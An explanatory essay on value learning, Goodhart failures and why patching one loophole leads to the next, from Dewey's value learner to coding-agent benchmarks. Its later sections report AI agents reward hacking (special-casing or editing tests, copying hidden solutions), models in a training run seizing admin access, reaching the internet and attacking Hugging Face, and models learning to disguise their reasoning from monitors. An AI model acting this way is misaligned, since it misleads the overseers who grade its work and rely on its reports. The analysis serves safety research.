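# Learning human values under uncertainty, and why closing one loophole opens the next

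## What it means for a machine to learn values, and what counts as a loophole

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the system infers its goal from evidence about what people want, such as instructions, ratings or observed behaviour, instead of having designers specify the goal in full. Such a system, called a value learner, assigns a probability to each of several candidate goals and acts on what it has inferred so far. Researchers took up the idea because coding values directly into a machine seemed so hard. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) described direct coding as very challenging, with an ongoing risk that mistakes would do serious harm, and compared learning values during development to the way children acquire theirs.

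The usual mathematical form of a goal is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For a household robot told to tidy the living room, a programmer might start the room at ten points and subtract one for each object on the floor. The robot cannot be certain what its actions will lead to, so it calculates expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If carrying all the glasses out on one tray has a 90 percent chance of producing a room worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of a room worth 0, the expected utility is 9. The robot will prefer the tray to a slower method certain to produce a room worth 8.

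The arithmetic is correct, but the score is only a proxy for what the household cares about. A room gets ten points even if everything in it has been thrown in the dustbin. The programmer can add a clause about dustbins, and then one about cupboards that nobody can open any more, but can never be sure that the list is complete. Soares makes the general point in *The Value Learning Problem* that even a superintelligent machine will act as it was programmed to, and that the formal specification could match its programmers' intentions poorly.

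### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed leaving the utility function open. The designers supply a set of candidate functions and an account of what counts as evidence for or against each one. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates. In symbols:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid e, a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

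Here *a* is an action the agent could take now, and *e* is everything it has done and observed so far. Each *h* is a complete history, consisting of *e* and one possible future, and P(*h* | *e*, *a*) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*. Each *u* is a candidate utility function, *u*(*h*) is the score it gives the history, and P(*u* | *h*) is the probability that the candidate is the correct one, given the evidence in that history. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for a single history, the outer sum averages over histories, and "arg max" means that the agent takes whichever action gives the largest total.

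The probabilities over candidate utility functions come from Bayesian updating. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a very simple version. The agent begins with a prior over a class of utility functions, meaning the probability it gives each one before seeing any evidence. It then observes a reward in some state and discards every function that assigns that state a value different from the reward. The remaining functions keep their relative weights. A chess program that started without knowing which board positions were good could learn it this way.

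Now suppose the household scores a photograph of the living room out of ten each evening, and the robot's designers have built it to learn what earns a high score. The robot has two hypotheses. The first, "clear surfaces" (probability 0.6), is that the score depends on how much bare table and floor the photograph shows. The second, "things in place" (probability 0.4), is that the score depends on whether books, toys and papers are in their usual spots. The robot can either sweep everything into one cupboard or put each item back where it belongs. The scores below are invented.

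| Action | Score under "clear surfaces" (0.6) | Score under "things in place" (0.4) | Expected score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep into the cupboard | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Put each item back | 7 | 8 | 7.4 | 7 |

A robot that simply adopted the likelier hypothesis would sweep, because under that hypothesis sweeping scores 10 and putting things back scores 7. The value learner puts things back, because doing so has an expected score of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4, compared with 6.0 for sweeping. This is the basic reason to hope that uncertainty makes a machine careful. A plan has a lower expected score if it would be terrible under a hypothesis the machine still considers possible, even when that hypothesis is the less likely one.

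The robot's care depends on the probabilities, though. Sweeping becomes the better choice once the probability of "clear surfaces" passes 8/11, or about 73 percent. At 90 percent, sweeping has an expected score of 9.0 and putting things back has 7.1, so the robot sweeps, even though there is a one in ten chance that the result is worth nothing.

Dewey's rule is a form of expected-value planning, which chooses the plan with the highest probability-weighted average score. Worst-case planning chooses the plan whose lowest score across the plausible hypotheses is highest. In the table, a worst-case planner puts each item back, since a lowest score of 7 is better than 0. It still does so at 73 percent and at 90 percent, as long as "things in place" is at all plausible.

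The weights on the candidates in the formula are the ones that would hold at the end of each possible future, after whatever the agent learns along the way. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* shows this in its paraphrase of Dewey's rule, which it illustrates with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. The tidying robot can therefore calculate the value of asking a question. Suppose the owner answers truthfully and the interruption lowers the score by one point. With probability 0.6 the answer is "clear surfaces" and the robot goes on to score 10; with probability 0.4 it is "things in place" and the robot scores 8. That averages 9.2, or 8.2 after subtracting the point for interrupting, which is higher than the 7.4 available without asking. The robot does not have to be programmed to ask, because asking raises its expected score when it does not yet know what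 earns a high one.

### Intended values, formal target and estimate

The example treats three things as one, though they can differ. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, labels them V, T and U. V is the intended values, meaning what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. T is the formal target, the quantity the designers built the system to learn about. U is the system's current estimate of T, and it is the score the system acts on.

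For the robot, V covers everything the household would care about in a tidy home, including being able to find a passport in a hurry. T is the evening score for the photograph. U is the robot's prediction of that score, which for a value learner is the inner sum in Dewey's formula.

A loophole is a plan that scores high on U and low on V, and it can arise in two different ways. Suppose first that a half-finished jigsaw is on the table, and none of the earlier photographs showed a jigsaw. The robot predicts a 9 for a bare table, so it breaks up the puzzle and boxes it. The household is furious and gives the room a 2. Here U was wrong about T, and the low score is evidence that corrects the mistake, so the robot will leave the next jigsaw alone.

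On another evening the robot pushes all the clutter behind the sofa, out of the camera's view. The household looks at the photograph and sincerely gives it a 10. The robot predicted a 10, so U matches T exactly, and each further score confirms the method. The designers created the gap between T and V when they chose photographs for the robot to learn from. If they now forbid the space behind the sofa, the robot may well choose the space behind the curtains next, a pattern called the nearest unblocked strategy.

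According to Arbital, learning affects these two cases very differently. As a system gathers experience and reasons better, U converges on T, and loopholes of the jigsaw kind tend to disappear. Nothing in that process moves T towards V. The obvious response, which the article grants anyone would want to try, is to tell the system that T, too, is only an estimate of V. But the designers must then define exactly what it means to treat something as an estimate of V, and that definition is another formal target that may contain its own mistake.

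### How proxies fail

The gap between a proxy and a goal is a familiar problem outside AI. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control, and the popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital mentions that IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which rewarded them for writing long programs. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal but cannot observe it fully, and so selects whatever scores above some threshold on a metric. In the robot's case, the goal is V and the metric is U.

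Regressional failure comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. For example, the restaurant with the best reviews in town is probably good, but probably not quite as good as its rating.

Extremal failure occurs when selecting on a metric leads to conditions where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer indicate storm damage just when the damage is worst.

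Causal failure occurs when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between a measure and what it is used to predict. A teacher who drills a class in exam technique may raise marks on two different tests, but a pupil's mark on one test then becomes a poorer guide to their mark on the other.

In adversarial failure, a second party with different aims exploits the metric. The standard example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

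These failures often occur together, but they are not equally serious. Regressional failure is unavoidable wherever the metric is inexact, but taken alone it is fairly mild. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with the observation that if goal and metric follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the option with the highest metric is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. The result is good, though not as good as its score suggests, a systematic shortfall called the optimiser's curse. In extremal failure, nothing ensures that the highest-scoring option is good. A robot that learned from ordinary cluttered rooms that more bare floor means a higher score might rank an empty flat, with the furniture out on the street, above anything it had seen. How far a system goes towards such extremes depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how many options it searches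 and how strongly it selects for high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant considered the problem especially critical for AI for this reason.

### Reward models

Most large language models go through a training stage that amounts to value learning in a loose sense. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, for instance, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the texts in the training corpus. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models from ETH Zurich, describes its standard form. Developers collect comparisons in which people see a prompt *x* and two answers, *y* and *y′*, and mark the one they prefer. They then train a neural network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, on the assumption that the scores predict people's choices as follows:

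$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. When one answer leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose that answer about 73 percent of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible under its predictions. The developers then use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

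For a language model, V is what people want from it, T is roughly the pattern of choices that the annotators would make, and U is the trained network's score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls human judgements "an indirect metric for the target reward", which means they are already a proxy before any network learns from them. An answer that scores well but serves people badly is a loophole in the sense defined above. When training drives a language model towards such answers, practitioners call this reward hacking.

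Not all training needs a learned reward. In mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer directly, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Reward Models*, but no such check exists for general conversation. A newer family of methods scores answers against written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish constitutions, which are lists of principles that apply to every prompt, from rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt or domain. They describe a constitution as a prior over evaluation criteria and a rubric as a draw from the posterior. This sounds very close to Dewey, but in their classification Constitutional AI, the best-known of these methods, puts all its probability on one fixed set of principles, and a large group of rubric methods generates a single checklist per prompt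 with no measure of its uncertainty.

The same holds for ordinary reward models. According to *RewardUQ*, most approaches produce a single number for each answer and ignore the uncertainty that comes from having limited human feedback. Wang and colleagues add that people also disagree with one another. In one widely used set of comparisons, annotators agreed only about 63 percent of the time. A single score cannot distinguish this disagreement from a lack of data. A lead of half a point predicts a 62 percent preference, but the network may output it because people split that way on such answers, or because its training data contained very few answers like them. A value learner in Dewey's sense would treat the two cases differently, since in the second it could still learn more about what people prefer. Some researchers train several reward models and use the spread of their scores as a measure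 of uncertainty, and some optimise for the worst case. But most current systems learn a single U and then optimise it, without an explicit distribution over utility functions.

Adding such a distribution is a natural next step. The hope, which Arbital discusses under the name of moral uncertainty, is that a system unsure which utility function is correct can avoid plans that might turn out very badly. But the system can only gauge its uncertainty about T, while people need it to be cautious wherever U differs from V. A cautious robot would leave the jigsaw table alone because it has no scores for rooms with puzzles in them. It would have no such reason for caution with the sofa, because it knows exactly what score the photograph will get. Does uncertainty about V remove loopholes, move them to places where the system is confident, or only delay them until the system has learned enough to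 stop hesitating?

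## Why forbidding one bad strategy leads to a similar one

After the ban, the tidying robot moves from the sofa to the curtains because its score still depends on what the camera can see. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general pattern in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. A system's search ranks some plan X highest, and its designers add a penalty that they think excludes X. The next-best plan may then be X′, a close variant that the penalty does not cover.

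Yudkowsky describes this as a series of rounds. Write U₁ for the system's original score, Πᵢ for the set of plans it can conceive of in round *i*, and Pᵢ for the penalty that the designers add in that round:

$$X_i = \arg\max_{x \in \Pi_i} U_i(x), \qquad U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - P_i(x)$$

Xᵢ is the highest-scoring plan in round *i*. The penalty Pᵢ(*x*) is large for every prohibited plan and zero for every other plan. Since the other plans keep their scores, their order does not change, and the search selects whichever of them already ranked highest. Suppose hiding things behind the sofa scores 10, hiding them behind the curtains scores 9.9, and putting everything back where it belongs scores 8. A penalty of 100 on hiding things behind the sofa lowers its score to −90, so the search selects hiding them behind the curtains.

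When a plan is forbidden, the search moves to the plan with the next-highest score. The new plan usually resembles the old one because whatever earned the old plan its score is probably present in similar plans too, although this isn't guaranteed. Armstrong argues this in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*: if a reward-maximising system attempted a behaviour at all, the behaviour probably scored well, so there are likely to be other high-scoring behaviours similar to it. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so next time it breaks a blue one. A robot that simply obeys such patches will break many vases, and Armstrong wanted to know whether a robot could instead infer the general rule from them.

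### A machine told to make people happy

Yudkowsky's main example begins with an early proposal in AI alignment to give an AI the goal of producing human happiness. He grants that the programmers succeed in giving the AI this goal, see its plans before it carries them out, and can still edit its utility function.

At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power. Its understanding of the world improves, and its search now includes plans it could not have represented before, such as giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin.

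| What the programmers penalise | What comes out on top next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs | Developing a new drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Building a separate machine to give people heroin |
| Any machine forcibly giving people heroin | Paying humans to do it |
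| Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will | An advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the rubbish again |

The programmers write these patches with some care. Most cover much more than the one before, and one covers so much that the programmers have to narrow it to keep the AI from trying to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. After the last patch everything seems fine, but taking out the rubbish ranks first only because the AI's search has not yet reached anything that scores higher. The AI keeps becoming more capable, until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Its search then reaches a plan that no penalty covers, which is to alter people's brains so that they produce extreme quantities of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies.

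During the quiet period, the programmers cannot tell from the AI's behaviour that anything is wrong, because a system with the right goal would also take out the rubbish. Yudkowsky therefore worries about the ordinary incentive to fix whatever is visibly wrong with today's system, since such fixes may not survive a large gain in capability. He concedes that the story might end well if the AI reliably kept checking new kinds of plan with its users and never deceived them, but he would not want to rely on that. He would prefer a system that keeps to approved kinds of action to one that works through everything its designers forgot to forbid.

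### When to expect the pattern

According to Arbital, designers should expect this problem under three conditions. One is that the system selects plans for their consequences, or runs some other search that can find a substitute when its first choice is unavailable. In the example, heroin scores well because it leads to happiness, so anything else that leads to happiness also scores well. A robot that followed a fixed list of movements wouldn't look for a substitute. If someone deleted the step in which it pushes clutter behind the sofa, it would leave the clutter on the floor.

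Another condition is a domain so rich that the designers cannot be sure they have described all the relevant alternatives. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is not that rich. If a program is penalised for playing in the centre, its designers can check that none of the other eight squares does almost the same job while falling outside the definition of "centre". Nobody can check every chemical that acts like heroin, let alone every trick with a similar effect.

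The remaining condition is that the designers have no complete specification of what they value in that domain. Chess programmers do have one, an exact definition of a won position, so they don't need an endless series of patches to tell the program which positions are good. This holds even though chess is much too large to check exhaustively and human players often can't tell for certain which moves win. Yudkowsky adds that a primitive chess program might still show the pattern. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board, a ban on that move might lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead. Better play would cure this habit, but only because the program's formal target T is exactly right and the fault is in its estimate U.

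The instruction "make people happy, but not in some weird way that nobody would want" would cover everything if the system already had a full concept of what people consider worthless. Arbital compares this with "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules with an extremely complicated boundary. If the system lacks the full concept, the designers must convey it through prohibitions and examples, and Yudkowsky doubts that any set of examples humans could put together would settle every dimension of it.

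Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments under the article, though he did not dispute the mechanism. He thought that maximising some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked so hopeless that reasonable people would not build such a system. He concluded that if people cannot explicitly define what they want, they need a system that does not maximise anything explicitly defined. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will maximise *anything* over a rich space of options. He expected that they would. The two were discussing "approval agents", which are meant to take the actions a human would approve of, and he expected these to maximise something too once someone had worked out the design in more detail.

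Christiano's prediction about what people would build has not proved very accurate. AI companies do train models to maximise scores, and they respond to bad behaviour with added instructions, penalties and access restrictions. But a trained language model does not search exhaustively, which affects how often these fixes work.

### The arithmetic of incomplete coverage

Suppose that 10,000 of the plans available to a system are bad for people but score higher than the plan its designers intended. A patch that rules out 99.9 percent of them still leaves ten. All ten outscore the intended plan, so the search picks the highest-scoring one, which is also bad for people.

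Suppose there are a million plans in total, and the other 990,000 are harmless. If a system chooses at random, the patch reduces its chance of picking a bad plan from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 99,000, making it roughly a thousand times safer. If the system always picks the highest-scoring plan, it is certain to pick a bad one both before and after the patch.

Partial coverage does nothing for the designers of such a system, and full coverage is hard to get. If the patch has an independent 99.9 percent chance of catching each bad plan, then the probability that it catches all 10,000 is

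$$0.999^{10\,000} \approx 0.000045,$$

or about 1 in 22,000. To have even odds of catching them all, the designers would need a patch that is 99.993 percent reliable on each one.

The patch also does not push the system much further down its list. If the ten bad plans that survive it are scattered at random through the ranking of all 10,000, the best of them will on average rank about 909th, which is within the top tenth. In practice, people write patches against plans they have seen or thought of, so the survivors will not be a random sample. They will tend to be plans that nobody foresaw, and people may also be slower to recognise them as bad.

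Uncertainty about values does not by itself change this calculation. A value learner averages a plan's score over its hypotheses about what people value, and a penalty lowers that average just as it would lower a score from a fixed objective. A bad plan that avoids the penalty only has to score well on average. The result could be different if the learner treated the patch as evidence about which hypotheses are correct.

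The calculation is too pessimistic, though. It assumes that a patch catches or misses each bad plan independently, but a real patch often catches or misses a whole group of similar plans. A rule against hiding things anywhere outside the camera's view covers the sofa, the curtains and the cupboard at once. The calculation also assumes that the system examines every plan. A system that stops after trying a few may never find the ten that the patch missed.

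### A wargame and a drug ban

Something like this happened to a computer program long before anyone trained a language model. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived a program called Eurisko in 1976 to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. As *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes, the program gathers examples of a concept, looks for regularities in them, forms hypotheses, tests these by experiment and makes new definitions from what it has learned. Lenat mostly used it in fields that a computer could represent completely, such as mathematics and games, because it could run its own experiments there. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* reports results for eight fields, including the design of naval fleets.

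The fleets were for a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller, where each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the program arrived at its winning design after weeks of experiment and some 10,000 simulated battles. By the usual account, its 1981 fleet consisted of a very large number of small, heavily armed ships that hardly moved. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make a fleet's mobility count for more. Eurisko's next entry destroyed its own damaged ships. This kept the fleet's mobility high enough for Lenat to enter much the same kind of fleet as before, and he won again.

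A reader of Armstrong's post on patches suggested the case to him as a real example, with the change of rules as the patch. It fits quite well, but it has weaknesses as evidence. The story depends largely on Lenat's own word, and sceptics have questioned how much of the work the program did. Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, because he had to spot errors in the program's rules that would otherwise have wasted enormous amounts of time. The fleet was also a loophole only from the organisers' point of view, since Lenat wanted to win and the fleet won.

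Arbital describes a similar habit among people who expect no penalty as long as they obey the letter of the law. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, people often replace it with a similar one that the law's wording just fails to cover. For example, chemists can alter the fentanyl molecule in many small ways, and for years governments banned the resulting drugs one by one while producers moved on to the next. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) put the whole family of fentanyl-related substances under temporary control, and China introduced a class-wide ban in May 2019. A class-wide ban is a far better patch than a list of names because it defines the banned substances by their chemical structure, but it doesn't cover nitazenes, which have a different structure. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba developed these powerful opioids in the 1950s, and they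 began to appear on the illegal market in about 2019. In 2020 the DEA was again banning a drug by name, this time the nitazene isotonitazene.

The timing does not prove that the bans caused the shift, since producers may have had other reasons to try something new. The bans also partly worked, because new fentanyl variants became much rarer. But a definition that covered an entire chemical family still left out other families.

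### Coding agents and their tests

Software is the easiest place to look for this pattern in current AI. Developers give an AI agent a programming task, which it works on by running commands and editing files, and they use automated tests to judge whether it succeeded. The tests are a proxy for working software. They give an exact score, and people can read a record of what the agent did.

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 took shortcuts of this kind in 30.4 percent of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of its attempts at another set of software tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and gives a possible reason for the gap, that the agent could see the scoring function in the first set. METR also tried adding a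 sentence or two to the instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

| What METR added to the instructions | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would support Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

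Rogero's table has no sample sizes, so differences of ten or fifteen points may be noise and are not enough to conclude that mentioning the designer's intentions raises the rate. But no wording brought the rate below 70 percent. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate and smaller test, also found that o3 often took shortcuts even when told not to.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes shortcuts unambiguous by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks and alters their tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might imply that a function should return 2, while the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell models to put the specification first, so any model that passes must have violated it. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the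 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing real software projects with many files, but only 2.9 percent of the self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

Zhong and colleagues then compared four prompts on a version of LiveCodeBench whose tests contradicted one another. All four included a ban, in capital letters, on modifying the tests. Under the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The models had no tools for editing files here, so they could hardly have broken the ban. Across their experiments, Zhong and colleagues found several ways of cheating that leave the tests untouched, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the answer needed to pass it, or code that counts how many times it has run and changes its answer accordingly.

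The strictest prompt told the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape their code around the tests. With this prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent, but o3's only fell to 33 percent. The benefit was much smaller on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 54 percent under a strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55 to 50 percent.

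Instructions may have worked much better on the LiveCodeBench problems than in METR's test because the strict prompt gave the model something acceptable to do instead, while METR's sentences only asked for restraint. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks were different, but another result supports this explanation. When Zhong and colleagues let models hand a faulty task back to a human and end the session, GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Prohibitions remove bad plans from the model's ranking only one family at a time, so it helps to also offer an approved way out, which puts a good plan near the top.

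Restricting access to the tests had mixed results. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways. This restriction worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, whose main method of cheating had been to edit the tests. An exhaustive search would have switched to another method, but Opus 4.1 apparently switched much less often than one would expect from the argument.

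### What it takes for a repair to hold

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the most direct test of patching in September 2026. They examined 3,810 successful attempts by AI agents on five benchmarks. One language model judged whether each success was legitimate, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers counted a success as a violation only if the record showed a concrete way of bypassing the task, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a link between it and the grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed on the full three-way verdict in 31 cases, and the automated judges matched them in all 31.

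When they found a violation, they tried to repair the task and then ran new agents on it. In one case, an agent had found the official solution in the version history of a software project and copied it. Removing the solution from the agent's working copy of the project solved this, whether a person or an automated tool made the change. Changing the instructions or the grader would not have solved the problem.

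In another task, three models were supposed to reconstruct the description of an industrial robot, but each downloaded a published version from a different place. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off outside network access entirely. They then gave each model three fresh attempts, none of which reached the published description. Claude Fable 5 solved the task legitimately once, and the other eight attempts failed, so the task was evidently very hard without the shortcut, but possible.

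One repair did go wrong in the way Yudkowsky describes. It blocked the route an agent had used to reach a hidden test, and the recorded steps no longer worked when the researchers replayed them, so the repair was complete by the usual standard. But a readable copy of the test remained elsewhere in the system, and live agents read it in one attempt in seven. The researchers removed the copy and tried again with two models. Neither reached the hidden material, and one attempt passed honestly.

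Luo and colleagues conclude that closing one route to protected information is different from closing the channel, meaning all the ways of getting at that information. Replaying an old exploit only tests whether its route is closed. Their final patches all held, but they caution that this result covers particular agents making a limited number of attempts on three tasks. In the failed repair, six of the seven attempts did not find the second copy. Today's agents can miss an open loophole, which may be part of the reason a repair looks good after a few runs.

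Luo and colleagues have also had success with this basic idea. In their method, one AI system looks for exploits, another changes the grader to reject them, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass. On one benchmark, this cut the attacking system's success rate from 62 percent to zero. The method relies on many rounds of patching before the benchmark goes into use, an opportunity the programmers in the happiness example did not have.

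In the same study, more capable models did not always break the rules more often. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the violation rate among the tasks compared rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the recent declines to better alignment. They had not standardised the agents' access to project histories or the internet, so the newest models may have had fewer opportunities to break the rules. Rogero also finds the wider evidence mixed, and mentions one benchmark on which more capable models took fewer shortcuts.

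Patching is harder when developers don't know what to look for. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but the accounts of incidents in his report come mainly from the AI companies themselves. In one incident, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months of training. At first they used it to pass messages to one another, and later they had administrator control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July 2026. It withdrew the administrator access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued the training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

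### Shortcuts, scores and motives

A model's shortcuts can also make its capabilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model had exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a disallowed method.

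| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR had detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

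None of this establishes that the models generally aim to get high scores by any means. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and the ImpossibleBench results support this. A model that copies a solution from a project's history may have a settled disposition to do whatever the grader rewards, or it may have learned a habit in training that appears only in tasks that look like tests. Rogero cites some evidence for the first, broader explanation. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained a version of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users, its developers and the grading program preferred, then tested what it did when those preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also engaged in far more deception and sabotage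 of safety research. These experiments are better evidence about motives than a count of shortcuts, but they concern particular models under particular kinds of training.

Penalising the shortcuts that people detect is itself a patch, because a model can still take the same shortcuts where people will not detect them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use another AI system to check that reasoning for signs of cheating. Rogero reports that when developers build such a check into the training signal, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating. OpenAI had avoided training against the written reasoning, and METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because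 they could have learned to evade detection.

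## Treating an instruction as evidence of what was meant

The main proposal for avoiding an endless series of patches is to build a system that treats each patch as an example of a broader rule. People do this routinely. One reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave the example of a child who breaks a white vase while sweeping a shop. When his grandfather shouts at him, the child understands that he shouldn't break anything else in the shop either.

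Armstrong's cleaning robot has to reach the same conclusion from its growing list of bans, which covers white, blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases and black ones with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong points out that even a single ban needs some interpretation, because it has to apply at all times, in every room and under any lighting.

A value learner can treat the bans as evidence of what the household cares about. Suppose the robot starts with three hypotheses, that the household cares about white vases only, all vases, or everything breakable. The ban on blue vases eliminates the first, but all five bans fit the other two. To interpret the bans correctly, the robot has to consider the circumstances in which people issued them. The household banned breaking vases because the robot broke vases, and nobody has yet had a reason to ban breaking mirrors. Suppose the robot instead assumed that the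 household had picked the five items at random from the breakable things it valued. If the household valued everything breakable, and vases made up a tenth of those things, all five picks would be vases only once in 100,000 times, so the robot would become nearly certain that only vases mattered.

Armstrong's harder list bans breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying orders from someone who is drunk. He wanted to know whether a system could get from examples like these to a rule such as "don't imprison small children" without simply learning to manipulate the person who issues the bans. One commenter was hopeful because neural networks tend to fit the simplest pattern that explains their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this only helps when the right hypothesis is the simple one. If people reward a system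 by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" explains every reward the system has received, and it is simpler than any account of what pleased people.

### A stated guess and its error

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, applied the idea to the goal as a whole. Designers would give the system a utility function of the form

$$U = W + \Delta$$

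where W is their best attempt to write down the intended values V, and Δ is a model of how that attempt probably falls short. (Armstrong himself uses V for the proxy and U for the intended values.) The patch "avoid X" becomes "I am telling you to avoid X", a fact about the designers that the system can learn from.

Armstrong compares this with image recognition. A network that treated each photograph of a dog as a separate patch would classify an image as a dog only if it closely matched one of those photographs, and everything else as a cat. Real networks treat the photographs as examples of a broader category, and he asks whether a system could treat people's attempts to define their values in the same way.

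He also thinks AI designers, unlike employers, can make their doubts about a goal part of the goal, if they can describe those doubts. A company's owners may judge a manager by the share price because success is hard to measure, but the manager has aims of his own, and a more complicated target gives him more ways to cheat. By contrast, an AI system's goal is whatever its designers put into it.

In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses one point for each step and 100 for crushing a baby. With only these two penalties, the robot steers around the baby but drives over some vases that people also cared about. To avoid setting a penalty for every object by hand, the designers extrapolate from some labelled examples. They tell the robot that people value about one object in six, and that it loses ten points for crushing a valued object.

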